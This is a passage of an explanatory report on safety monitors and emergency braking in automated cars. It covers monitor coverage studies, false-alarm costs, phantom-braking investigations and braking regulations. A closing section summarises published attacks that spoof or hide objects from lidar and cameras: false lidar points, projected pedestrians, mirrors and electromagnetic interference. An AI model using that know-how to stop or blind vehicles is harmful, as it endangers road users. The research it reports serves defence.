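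Tests that paired a monitor with a version of Apollo it wasn't built for give a partial answer, because the three versions tend to crash in different situations. The monitor built for Apollo 3.5 prevented only about 74% of Apollo 6.0's crashes. Monitors built for the newer versions lost almost no effectiveness on 3.5, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to driving habits that the newer versions inherited from it.

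Mismatched monitors also raised more false alarms. In safe runs, they raised them in 2.7% to 8.6% of quarter-second intervals, compared with 0.5% to 1.8% for matched monitors. Even the matched rates amount to 76 to 255 intervals with false alarms per hour of driving, although several consecutive intervals may belong to one stop.

*D2MON* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a related study from the same department, tested a nearly identical monitor on Apollo 3.5. The car crashed in 62.2% of 500 runs without the monitor and in 0.6% (three runs) with it. The paper also gives the number of crashes without the monitor as 313 in one place and 303 in another, but this makes little difference to the result. The similarity between the training and test scenarios matters more, because the 500 runs were speed variations of one base scenario for each of only two groups of crashes, and the monitor had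 been trained on variations of the same two groups.

In a stricter test, described in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a monitor to UniAD, a large network that turns camera images into a planned path. The monitor reads UniAD's internal data about the plan and each road user, and the distances between the plan and each road user's predicted path. It learned from past examples which plans lead to collisions.

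The researchers tested monitor-triggered braking in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that turns recordings of real streets into new camera images and adds a vehicle on a collision course. They trained the monitor and set its alarm threshold on some streets, then tested it on others. At the first alarm, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and stayed stopped until the end of the run. They made 1,000 runs and also tested a simple rule that brakes the car when UniAD's own predictions show another road user overlapping the planned path.

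| Position of the other vehicle | Crashes without a monitor | With the simple rule | With the learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

The monitor prevented about 63% of the crashes, compared with at least 97% for the monitors tested on variants of their training crashes. Unfamiliar streets can't explain the whole difference, because the systems and the crashes also differ. Part of the difference comes from oncoming vehicles, since a car that has stopped may still be in their way. Braking works almost perfectly against a stationary vehicle. The simple rule alone prevented almost half of the crashes, which makes the learned monitor's result less impressive. A variant of the learned monitor without the distance data did better against oncoming vehicles,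 with crashes in 43.6% of runs, but slightly worse overall.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor depends on UniAD's own perception. On recorded drives, Xiong and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor raised an alarm in 10% of harmless moments. It then recognised 79% of the dangerous plans when UniAD had detected the object it was about to hit, but only 17.5% when UniAD hadn't. A monitor of this kind is therefore much better at catching bad planning than at catching dangers the driving system has failed to detect.

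Every scenario in NeuroNCAP is dangerous, so the braking test could not measure availability. The recorded drives give some idea of how often the monitor would raise false alarms. At one false alarm every two minutes, it detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on which of four planning networks it monitored. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. An episode counted as dangerous if the planned path came within a metre of another road user, a much broader category than a crash. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that the monitor is ready for real cars.

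### Which crashes count

*SALUS* and *D2MON* count only crashes that are the automated car's fault, so the score improves even if braking keeps the car from hitting the vehicle in front but causes the vehicle behind to hit the automated car.

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, report both kinds of crash. They added an emergency brake to a learned driving system for a competition in the simulator AlpaSim. A separate detector finds road users in the front camera's image, and the software measures the gap *d* to the nearest one along the planned path and the speed *c* at which the gap is closing. It then calculates the usable distance *g* and the deceleration *a* that the situation requires:

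*g* = *d* − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × *c*

*a* = *c*²/(2*g*)

The 2.5 metres are the distance the car should keep when it stops, and the 0.4 seconds allow for delays. The car brakes if *g* falls to zero or *a* exceeds 3 m/s². If it is closing on another car at 10 m/s, the required deceleration *a* is 2.7 m/s² at a gap of 25 metres, so the emergency brake stays off. At 20 metres, *a* is 3.7 m/s², and the car brakes.

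Across 150 scenes, the brake reduced the number with an at-fault collision from 35 to 12, but the number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. If no scene had both kinds of collision, the number with either kind fell from 50 to 37. That is a drop of about a quarter, compared with two thirds for at-fault collisions alone. A second set of runs showed the same pattern. The competition's scoring hardly penalises rear-end collisions, but Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that such collisions would be a serious hazard on real roads.

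The brake was also tuned on recordings of the same 150 scenes, so even the reduction in at-fault collisions may be smaller in other scenes. With the brake, the car caused a collision in three scenes that it had previously completed with a full score.

Six of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved an obstacle about 2 metres to the side of the planned path, which entered the monitored corridor too late or not at all. The researchers had narrowed the corridor because parked cars kept triggering the brake. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* shows that the corridor's shape matters as well as its width. In simulated turns with an obstacle at the outer edge, a corridor that covered the full area swept by the car's body detected the obstacle in every trial, early enough for the car to stop. A corridor shaped like a parallelogram detected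 it too late, and a simple strip often missed it.

Researchers also have to decide which crashes a braking monitor could have prevented. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) excludes impacts from the side or rear, and crashes in which the need to brake arose too late, which at 50 km/h means less than 2.7 seconds before contact. By this definition, most collisions on the 155 CARLA routes it used were not preventable. In *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of robot navigation, braking was still possible after the first moment of the run in 309 of 316 collisions. A monitor that prevented every preventable crash would have a coverage of 98% in *Dual Stress* but less than half in *Check Your Blind Spots*. Coverage figures from different tests are therefore comparable only if the tests contain similar crashes.

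To compare monitors fairly, *Dual Stress* allowed each type of alarm the same 10% false-alarm rate in harmless scenarios. Its new alarm measures the strain that safety limits put on the robot's path planner. In 85 of the 2,000 scenarios, this alarm gave a timely warning of a collision that all 15 conventional detectors missed. In 18 scenarios, only the distance-based alarms warned in time. A robot that reacted to both kinds would therefore get timely warnings of more collisions, but also more false alarms.

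In *DURA-CPS* (2025), a language model planned a car's manoeuvres in the CARLA simulator, and a monitor triggered an emergency brake when it judged a manoeuvre unsafe. The monitor raised an alarm in 35 of 90 runs, and the car crashed in 8. *DURA-CPS* credits the emergency brake for most of the difference. But some of the alarms may have been false, so the two figures alone are not enough to tell how many crashes the braking prevented. Comparing runs with and without braking would be a better measure.

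### When a better controller makes the monitor less effective

All these results apply to one version of a driving system, but manufacturers keep retraining their systems. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how an unchanged monitor performs when the controller improves.

The researchers trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA driving simulator and saved a version at each of five stages of training. The monitor uses a lidar and no machine learning. It tracks objects in front of the car and brakes when their distance and relative speed indicate a coming collision. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

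Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the same drive with the monitor on. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, which is enough time to stop from the car's top speed of 50 km/h. If it could brake earlier, a false alarm could change the rest of the trip, and the car might never reach the situation in which it crashed. This restriction keeps the same danger in both drives, so the researchers can measure coverage directly.

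These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, controller alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The monitor helped at every stage. But from stage 2 to stage 5, the controller's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, while its crash rate with the monitor did not improve. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, the rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. The effect was largest with twice as many vehicles on the road. There, the stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it.

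Over 1,000 kilometres in the lightest traffic, the stage 2 controller would cause 500 crashes, of which the monitor would prevent 380, leaving 120. The stage 5 controller would cause 290, of which the monitor would prevent 165, leaving 125. The extra training removed 210 crashes, but overall they were crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway.

This could happen, for example, if a controller learned to brake for cars directly ahead, which a lidar monitor detects easily, but still hit objects that appeared suddenly from the side. This example is hypothetical, because the paper doesn't break the crashes down by type. The monitor itself hadn't become worse, but the remaining crashes, whatever their type, were harder for it to prevent.

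The result undermines a convenient way of proving that a car is safe. Engineers could measure the controller's crash rate and the monitor's coverage separately, then multiply the crash rate by the share of crashes the monitor misses. If a controller would crash once in a million kilometres and its monitor has a coverage of 99%, the two together should crash once in 100 million kilometres, which is too far to test easily. But the coverage figure no longer applies once engineers retrain the controller. In the experiment, combining the stage 5 controller's crash rate with the coverage measured at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the measured rate.

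Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car was so immature that even at stage 5, in the lightest traffic, the controller alone crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres. All five stages also come from one training run, and another might have produced a different mix of crashes.

The design also excluded every crash that braking might cause. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of frames, or 144 to 360 frames per hour at the simulator's ten frames a second, but these had no effect on the drive. In real traffic, braking in response to some of them could lead to rear-end collisions. Terrosi and colleagues point out that such collisions could make the effect of retraining worse, for instance if a controller learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely on its own but the monitor braked halfway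 through them.

They conclude that engineers have to test the controller and the monitor together after every retraining. They also ask whether coverage would fall even faster if the controller learned from the monitor's alarms, as the small rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* did. Such training would mainly remove the mistakes the monitor can already catch. *SALUS* proposes building a new monitor for each version of the controller, which could keep the two matched, but engineers would then have to test two new components instead of one.

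## What do false alarms cost when they trigger the brakes?

In most of the simulator tests, a needless stop did no harm beyond lost driving time. On a real road, it can injure a passenger or cause a rear-end collision. Needless stops can also easily outnumber useful ones, because a car is almost never in imminent danger.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that an automated car meets one real hazard in 1,000 hours of driving, meaning a situation that would end in a crash without intervention. Its monitor detects 95% of these hazards in time. It also raises 0.036 false alarms an hour, the rate that a three-frame persistence check achieves if false alarms are independent and nobody causes them on purpose. Over 1,000 hours, that makes 0.95 correct alarms and 36 false ones on average. The share of correct alarms is

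*p* = 0.95/(0.95 + 36) = 0.026

If the car brakes at every alarm, only about one stop in 39 is warranted. A car driven 300 hours a year would make about 11 needless emergency stops a year and one warranted stop every three and a half years.

Better detection would barely increase the share of stops that are warranted. Even if the monitor detected every hazard, only one stop in 37 would be warranted. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise that to one in five. For half of the stops to be warranted, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 1,050 hours. In the earlier example of low sun, where long runs of false alarms made the car brake needlessly 29 times an hour, only one stop in about 30,000 would be warranted.

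Tests tend to hide the problem because they contain so many crashes. In the motorway test by Cheng and colleagues, 25 of the 75 runs ended in a crash, so a monitor that raised its alarms at random would have been right about a third of the time. Of the runs with an alarm, 37% ended in a crash, which is far more than one in 39 but only slightly more than random alarms would have achieved.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the car is. Outside a school at the end of the day, a hazard might come once in 20 hours instead of once in 1,000. With the same monitor and the same rate of false alarms, 57% of alarms would then be correct. A designer therefore can't tell how likely an alarm is to be correct from the monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate alone.

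### When is braking worth the risk?

An alarm that is probably false can still justify braking if the possible harm is great and the stop is nearly harmless. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is correct, *q* the chance that braking then prevents the harm, and *H* the size of that harm. If the car carries on, the expected harm is *pH*. If it brakes, *pH*(1 − *q*) remains, and the stop adds an expected harm of its own, *C*. Braking is the better choice if *pH*(1 − *q*) + *C* is less than *pH*, which simplifies to

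*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

The harm from the stop itself, *C*, includes injuries to passengers, rear-end collisions and any harm the car causes while stopped in the road. *C* applies to every stop, warranted or not, because a following driver can hit the car either way. If braking can only soften an impact, *H* is the reduction in harm.

*C* depends considerably on speed. In the earlier example, where a driver follows one second behind at 120 km/h, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 48 km/h. If both cars start at 50 km/h instead, the difference is about 25 km/h. The table compares the two roads on a scale where 100 is the harm of the crash that the monitor is meant to prevent.

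| | City street, 50 km/h | Motorway, 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is correct (*p*) | 1 in 39 | 1 in 39 |
| Chance that braking prevents the harm (*q*) | 80% | 50% |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected benefit of braking** | **2.1** | **1.3** |
| Chance that the stop causes a collision | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Harm of that collision | 10 | 60 |
| **Expected harm of the stop (*C*)** | **0.1** | **3** |

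The car should brake in the city but not on the motorway, even though the same alarm is equally likely to be correct in both places. Braking is worthwhile in the city if at least one alarm in 800 is correct, but on the motorway at least one in 17 must be. The inputs behind these thresholds are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure, but the thresholds are so far apart that fairly large errors would still leave the city's lower.

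*C* also changes from moment to moment. If a rear-facing radar detects no traffic behind the car on a motorway, the main danger of braking temporarily disappears, although the car still has to get off the road before traffic arrives. A motorcycle close behind on a city street makes braking more dangerous.

The two kinds of alarm differ mainly in *q*, because an alarm about perception doesn't show that the danger is ahead. If braking helps in only one in ten of the cases where such an alarm is correct, the expected benefit falls to 0.26 on both roads. That is barely enough to justify a stop in the city and far too little on the motorway.

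The designer must also decide whose harm to include. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, makes the following driver responsible for the gap. A designer who leaves out every collision that would be someone else's fault will set *C* close to zero on the motorway, and the car will brake far too readily. Uber's engineers made the opposite mistake before the crash in Tempe. They feared false alarms, so they delayed all emergency braking by a second.

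### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes automatically for no visible reason. The best-documented case concerns Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records that the agency opened an investigation in February 2022, with 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports about 25,900 incidents and 695,000 cars by the time the agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026.

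The braking came from Tesla's driver-assistance functions, such as adaptive cruise control, and not from AEB, which works separately. In a typical complaint, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

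A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds brakes at about 3.4 m/s², less than half the deceleration of an emergency stop. In those two seconds it covers only about 7 metres less than it would at a steady speed. A driver following one second behind at 120 km/h has a gap of 33 metres, so 26 metres remain after the two seconds even if the driver doesn't react.

The absence of collisions is also fairly strong evidence that this kind of braking seldom causes one. If one incident in 8,600 led to a collision, 25,900 incidents would produce three on average, and the chance of none would be 5%. This assumes that the incidents are independent and that NHTSA would have learned of any collision.

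A false emergency stop is riskier because braking to a standstill uses up far more of the gap to the vehicle behind, and a driverless car has nobody on board to press the accelerator.

Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce false braking, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain most of the fall, but complaints had also risen whenever the news covered the problem, so fading publicity may explain some of it. NHTSA closed the case without requiring any action from Tesla because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

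Accounts from France describe more violent braking. The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’* reports that Ms Peyrache's car braked by itself on a clear motorway near Lyon and another car ran into it. Nobody was seriously hurt. She says the car lost its speed over three seconds. Stopping from 120 km/h in that time would require braking at 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres normally allow, so the braking probably took longer than she remembers or did not stop the car completely. The prosecutor's office declined a police request for a technical appraisal, so no expert established why the car braked.

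Peyrache has since gathered more than 600 accounts from other drivers. They show that the complaint is common, but a reliable estimate of how often false braking happens would also require the number of cars and the hours driven. The French authorities have been running technical investigations since August 2025, and J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"* reports that they have also published a questionnaire for drivers to help find recurring faults.

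False alarms also trigger the brakes on heavy trucks. NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of AEB activating with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, and the investigation was still open in late November 2026. In comments on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles, truckers said guardrails on curves and the shadows of overpasses can trigger the brakes.

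### Injuries without a collision

Hard braking can hurt the people inside a car even when nothing hits it. In September 2026, TechCrunch used records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, to report on injuries to test drivers, who sit at the wheel of automated cars during development. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025 and attributes them to sudden braking and swerving. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* more cautiously links many of the injuries, but not all, to such manoeuvres. The injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash.

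Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, most of them from aggressive braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

Engadget reports that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury and that the cars were often reacting to debris that wasn't there. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. According to SlashGear, the hard braking happens at almost any speed when the system wrongly detects something.

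These records can't give an injury rate per stop because they don't include the number of hard stops or the hours driven. They are also incomplete, since OSHA requires reports only in certain cases. They do show that a false stop can cause injury even on an empty road. Test drivers know that the car may brake without warning, but a robotaxi passenger may be leaning forward to pick up a bag when it does.

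### Collisions from behind

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox after its automated cars braked suddenly and two motorcycles ran into the back of them (The Washington Times, 2024). Sudden braking can harm the people behind a car more than its passengers, who may hardly notice an impact that throws a motorcyclist onto the road.

Waymo's overall record suggests that needless braking does not cause crashes on a large scale in its fleet. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. It counts only crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Waymo's cars were involved in 64 such crashes, or about 1.3 per million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

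Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 later crashes of driverless Waymo cars, each of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers had made serious mistakes in many of them, which is good evidence about blame. But a driver who hits a suddenly stopped car from behind has usually made a mistake too, by following too closely or looking away. A review of fault can therefore blame the driver and overlook the false alarm that led to the crash. The same thing happened after the collision near Lyon, where the other driver's insurance had to pay and Peyrache's own insurer showed little interest in why her car had braked.

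To measure the harm from false stops, researchers would need to know whether the automated car had a reason to brake each time it was hit from behind. Waymo's total crash rate doesn't show this, even if it is low.

### What AEB achieves in ordinary cars

Much more data exists for AEB in production cars. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without the technology. Cars with both a forward collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle in front 50% less often, but other vehicles ran into them from behind 20% more often.

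A larger 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction was 46% for cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% for those from 2021–2023, so newer systems seem to be better at preventing these crashes.

Cicchino's two figures still imply fewer collisions overall. Suppose that a group of cars without AEB would hit the car ahead 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. With AEB, the counts become 50 and 120, so the total falls from 200 to 170, or by 15%. The overall benefit is much smaller than the 50% suggests, as it was for the camera-based brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues tested in simulation. The extra collisions need not be due to false alarms, because a car that correctly brakes for an obstacle may also stop too abruptly for the driver behind. As more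 cars have AEB, the following car will increasingly brake by itself too.

These studies all concern obstacle alarms. Production AEB brakes only when a crash seems close, so *p* and *q* are both high at that moment. The studies therefore don't measure what happens when a car brakes because its perception has become doubtful, and their good results can't justify braking in that case.

### Tests for false braking

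Regulators would ideally limit the number of false activations per hour, but no track test can measure that rate. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one false activation per 1,000 hours, a tester would have to drive it for about 3,000 hours without one. The rules instead require the car to pass through a few scenes known to confuse sensors.

UN Regulation 152, which covers AEB in cars and light vans, has an appendix of "false reaction" scenarios, in which no collision is imminent and the system should not react. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan objected that the original scenarios came from the regulation for heavy vehicles on highways, and that nobody had checked whether they suited light vehicles in cities. The objection is reasonable, since a city car constantly passes close to parked cars and people on the kerb. Japan also questioned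 the ban on collision warnings in these scenarios.

A later amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020), improved the appendix and added rules for automatic deactivation. False activation remained on the agenda, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper on it from September 2025. India's standard for the same types of vehicle, AISC's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2026), refers to the UN regulation and has its own appendix of false-reaction scenarios.

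The US standard, FMVSS 127, has two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). In the first, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. Steel reflects radar strongly, so a system that relies heavily on radar might mistake the plate for a vehicle. In the second, the car drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart.

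Testers run each scene with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration the driver's own braking would produce. This limit allows some needless braking. A car that lost 10 mph over three seconds, at the mild end of the Tesla complaints, would slow at about 1.5 m/s² and could pass, but one that lost 15 mph in two seconds would fail.

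The scenes also leave out most of the triggers that drivers report. The test road is straight and dry, with no bridges or signs overhead, and testers don't drive towards a low sun. Each approach begins five seconds before the car reaches the plate or the gap, so running all four combinations once covers about 20 seconds of driving. A pass shows that the system can handle two known sources of error, but gives almost no information about its false-alarm rate on the road.

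Other parts of the standard make false alarms harder to avoid. The car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, without the driver's help, from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h. At 80 km/h on a dry road, the alarm must come at least 1.9 seconds before impact to be useful, half a second earlier than at 50 km/h. The obstacle is then more than twice as far away, and the driver has more time left to steer around it.

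This conflict is part of why the standard's future is uncertain. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and estimated it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the rule was challenged in court in January 2025 by the carmakers' association, which said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule.

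On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that current systems have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. It also asks for data on false braking and its risks. Despite the announcement's title, the extension is still open for public comment, and the 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts a final rule. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary and says it endangers everyone on the road.

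### Drivers who switch the system off

A driver who no longer trusts a system may turn it off, and then it can't prevent any crashes. UN Regulation 152, as reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, says that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they "encourage the driver to switch the system off".

One of the French drivers taking legal action over phantom braking says she disables emergency braking every time she uses her car, according to The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’*. Repeated visits to the dealer had not solved the problem. Her case shows that false alarms can lead a driver to turn the system off, but not how often this happens. In a study published in 2018, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked customers' cars at US dealerships and found front crash prevention switched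 on in more than 90% of them, but lane-keeping systems in only about half. Most drivers seem to tolerate a system unless it intervenes often.

Even a small loss of trust can outweigh a technical improvement. Suppose that an AEB system prevents 50% of the crashes it is meant to prevent, and that a more sensitive setting would raise this to 55% but also cause more false alarms. If more than about 9% of drivers permanently switch the system off because of them, the more sensitive setting prevents fewer crashes than the original.

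FMVSS 127 deals with this by barring carmakers from offering drivers a general control that turns AEB off. The exceptions include police cars, towing and low-range four-wheel drive, and in nearly all cases the system must return to its normal setting each time the car starts. The ban would keep drivers from losing AEB's benefits by switching it off. But if the system were faulty, a driver like the one in France could only press the accelerator or take the car to a repair shop, so it is even more important that the false-activation tests resemble the roads people drive on.

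## Can someone make the system brake on purpose?

The estimate that only one stop in 39 is warranted doesn't account for false alarms caused on purpose. If a car stops whenever its monitor raises an alarm, anyone who can cause an alarm can stop the car without breaking into its software or defeating the monitor. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes this point about images projected into a camera's view, which exploit the model's intended behavior rather than a flaw in it.

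Accidental false alarms mostly happen on ordinary stretches of road, but an attacker can wait until the car is on a motorway exit or outside a fire station. Robotaxis have already held up emergency crews by accident. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists another case, in which a car reportedly got in the way of an emergency medical vehicle near a fatal shooting.

### Hiding a hazard or inventing one

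Some attacks on perception hide a real hazard so that the car drives into it, while others make the car detect a hazard that doesn't exist so that it brakes unnecessarily.

Hiding a real object is usually more dangerous than faking one. In the motorway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from the perception system for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs.

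Changing the monitor's sensitivity alone can't protect the car against both attacks. Suppose the monitor brakes when the evidence for an obstacle exceeds a threshold, and a half-hidden pedestrian and a faint projected figure both score 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the car brakes for neither and hits the pedestrian, while at 0.3 it brakes for both. Making the monitor more sensitive therefore makes it harder to blind but easier to trigger. Only information that distinguishes the pedestrian from the projection helps against both attacks.

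Lidar-based object detectors show a similar pattern. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on recorded drives, with simulated false vehicles added to the lidar data and real ones erased. The detectors that missed the fewest erased vehicles generally accepted the most false ones (R² = 0.87 between the two rankings). CenterPoint, a 2021 detector that uses a single scan, accepted 32% of the false vehicles in the hardest test and missed 77% of the real ones when the erased sector was widest. MSF-8f, which combines eight scans, accepted 54% and missed 54%.

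These detectors differ in much more than sensitivity, so the trade-off may not be inevitable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method, pasting recorded vehicles into other scenes to give the network more examples, teaches it to accept vehicles that don't belong there. They also gave one detector a memory of which parts of the scene should be occupied. It then missed slightly fewer erased vehicles in all six tests, but accepted more false ones in five of them.

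### False cars, projected pedestrians and cardboard boxes

The early demonstrations each fooled a different part of the system. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used false lidar measurements to make Baidu's Apollo software detect a nonexistent vehicle just ahead. The strongest version of the attack worked about 75% of the time. In Apollo's simulator, the car braked from 43 km/h to a stop within a second. In another scenario, it stayed at a traffic light after the light had turned green.

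Stopping that quickly would require a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres allow. The simulator doesn't model physics and moves the car exactly as the software plans, so the test shows that the software decided to stop but not what would happen on a road. Cao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the detector's inner workings, and they did not try the attack on a moving car.

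In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, brake for a pedestrian that was only an image projected onto the road. The car also stopped in the middle of a road after a digital billboard showed a stop sign for 125 milliseconds. The researchers suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car responds to what its camera detects even when its radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing.

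The third demonstration, *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), targeted the planner, the software that decides whether to drive on, stop or change lanes. It didn't need to fool any sensor. The team's testing program, PlanFuzz, added harmless objects and road users to simulated scenes and looked for cases where the planner gave up a manoeuvre for no good reason. It found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, an open-source driving system. Seven of the flaws could stop the car permanently.

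In one simulation, the car stopped for cardboard boxes that were completely outside its lane, and it was still stopped half an hour later. In another, it waited indefinitely at an empty junction because the planner treated parked bicycles as traffic that had arrived first. A monitor for perception errors would not help, because the boxes and bicycles are real and the car detects them correctly.

Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to excessive caution and one to a probable programming error. The error is easy to fix, but the caution is harder because the same wide margins may keep the car from hitting someone. The researchers suggest margins that shrink at low speed, but leave the design to later work.

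### Attacks on newer systems

Lidar makers have since made false objects harder to create. Newer models vary the timing of their laser pulses and mark the pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), this hampers attacks that add objects, but attackers can still hide real ones. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and concluded that it is still difficult to place a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar, where it would cause immediate hard braking. A false object farther away can also cause hard braking if the car's software predicts that it will move into the car's path.

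Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, got around these safeguards with ordinary mirrors, which redirect the lidar's own light. Marking the pulses is unlikely to help, because the pulses are genuine. The mirrors created false obstacles that triggered emergency braking in a real test vehicle running Autoware. Mirrors can also hide a real object, such as a traffic cone.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide objects from a lidar, add false measurements or switch the lidar off. Switching it off may be the simplest way to stop a car designed to brake when it loses a sensor, and the monitor's alarm would be correct because the lidar would really be off.

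### Stepping in front of the car

All of these attacks need some preparation, but a pedestrian can stop an automated car just by stepping in front of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this as a game of chicken, in which each side gains by going first but both lose badly if neither yields. With a human driver, the pedestrian usually waits because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. An automated car predictably yields, so the pedestrian can safely go first.

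Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pedestrian values crossing immediately at 1 and being hit at −100,000. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 100,000. If that chance is one in 1,000 with a human driver and one in a million with an automated car, the pedestrian waits for the human driver but walks in front of the automated car. More reliable brakes strengthen the incentive to step out. UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, notes that this could favour neighbourhoods built around pedestrians but also slow automated cars down so much that fewer people want them.

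The argument comes from a model, not from observations of real pedestrians. It also requires people to know which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. That was a serious objection in 2018, but today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors. A pedestrian can still misjudge the car's stopping distance.

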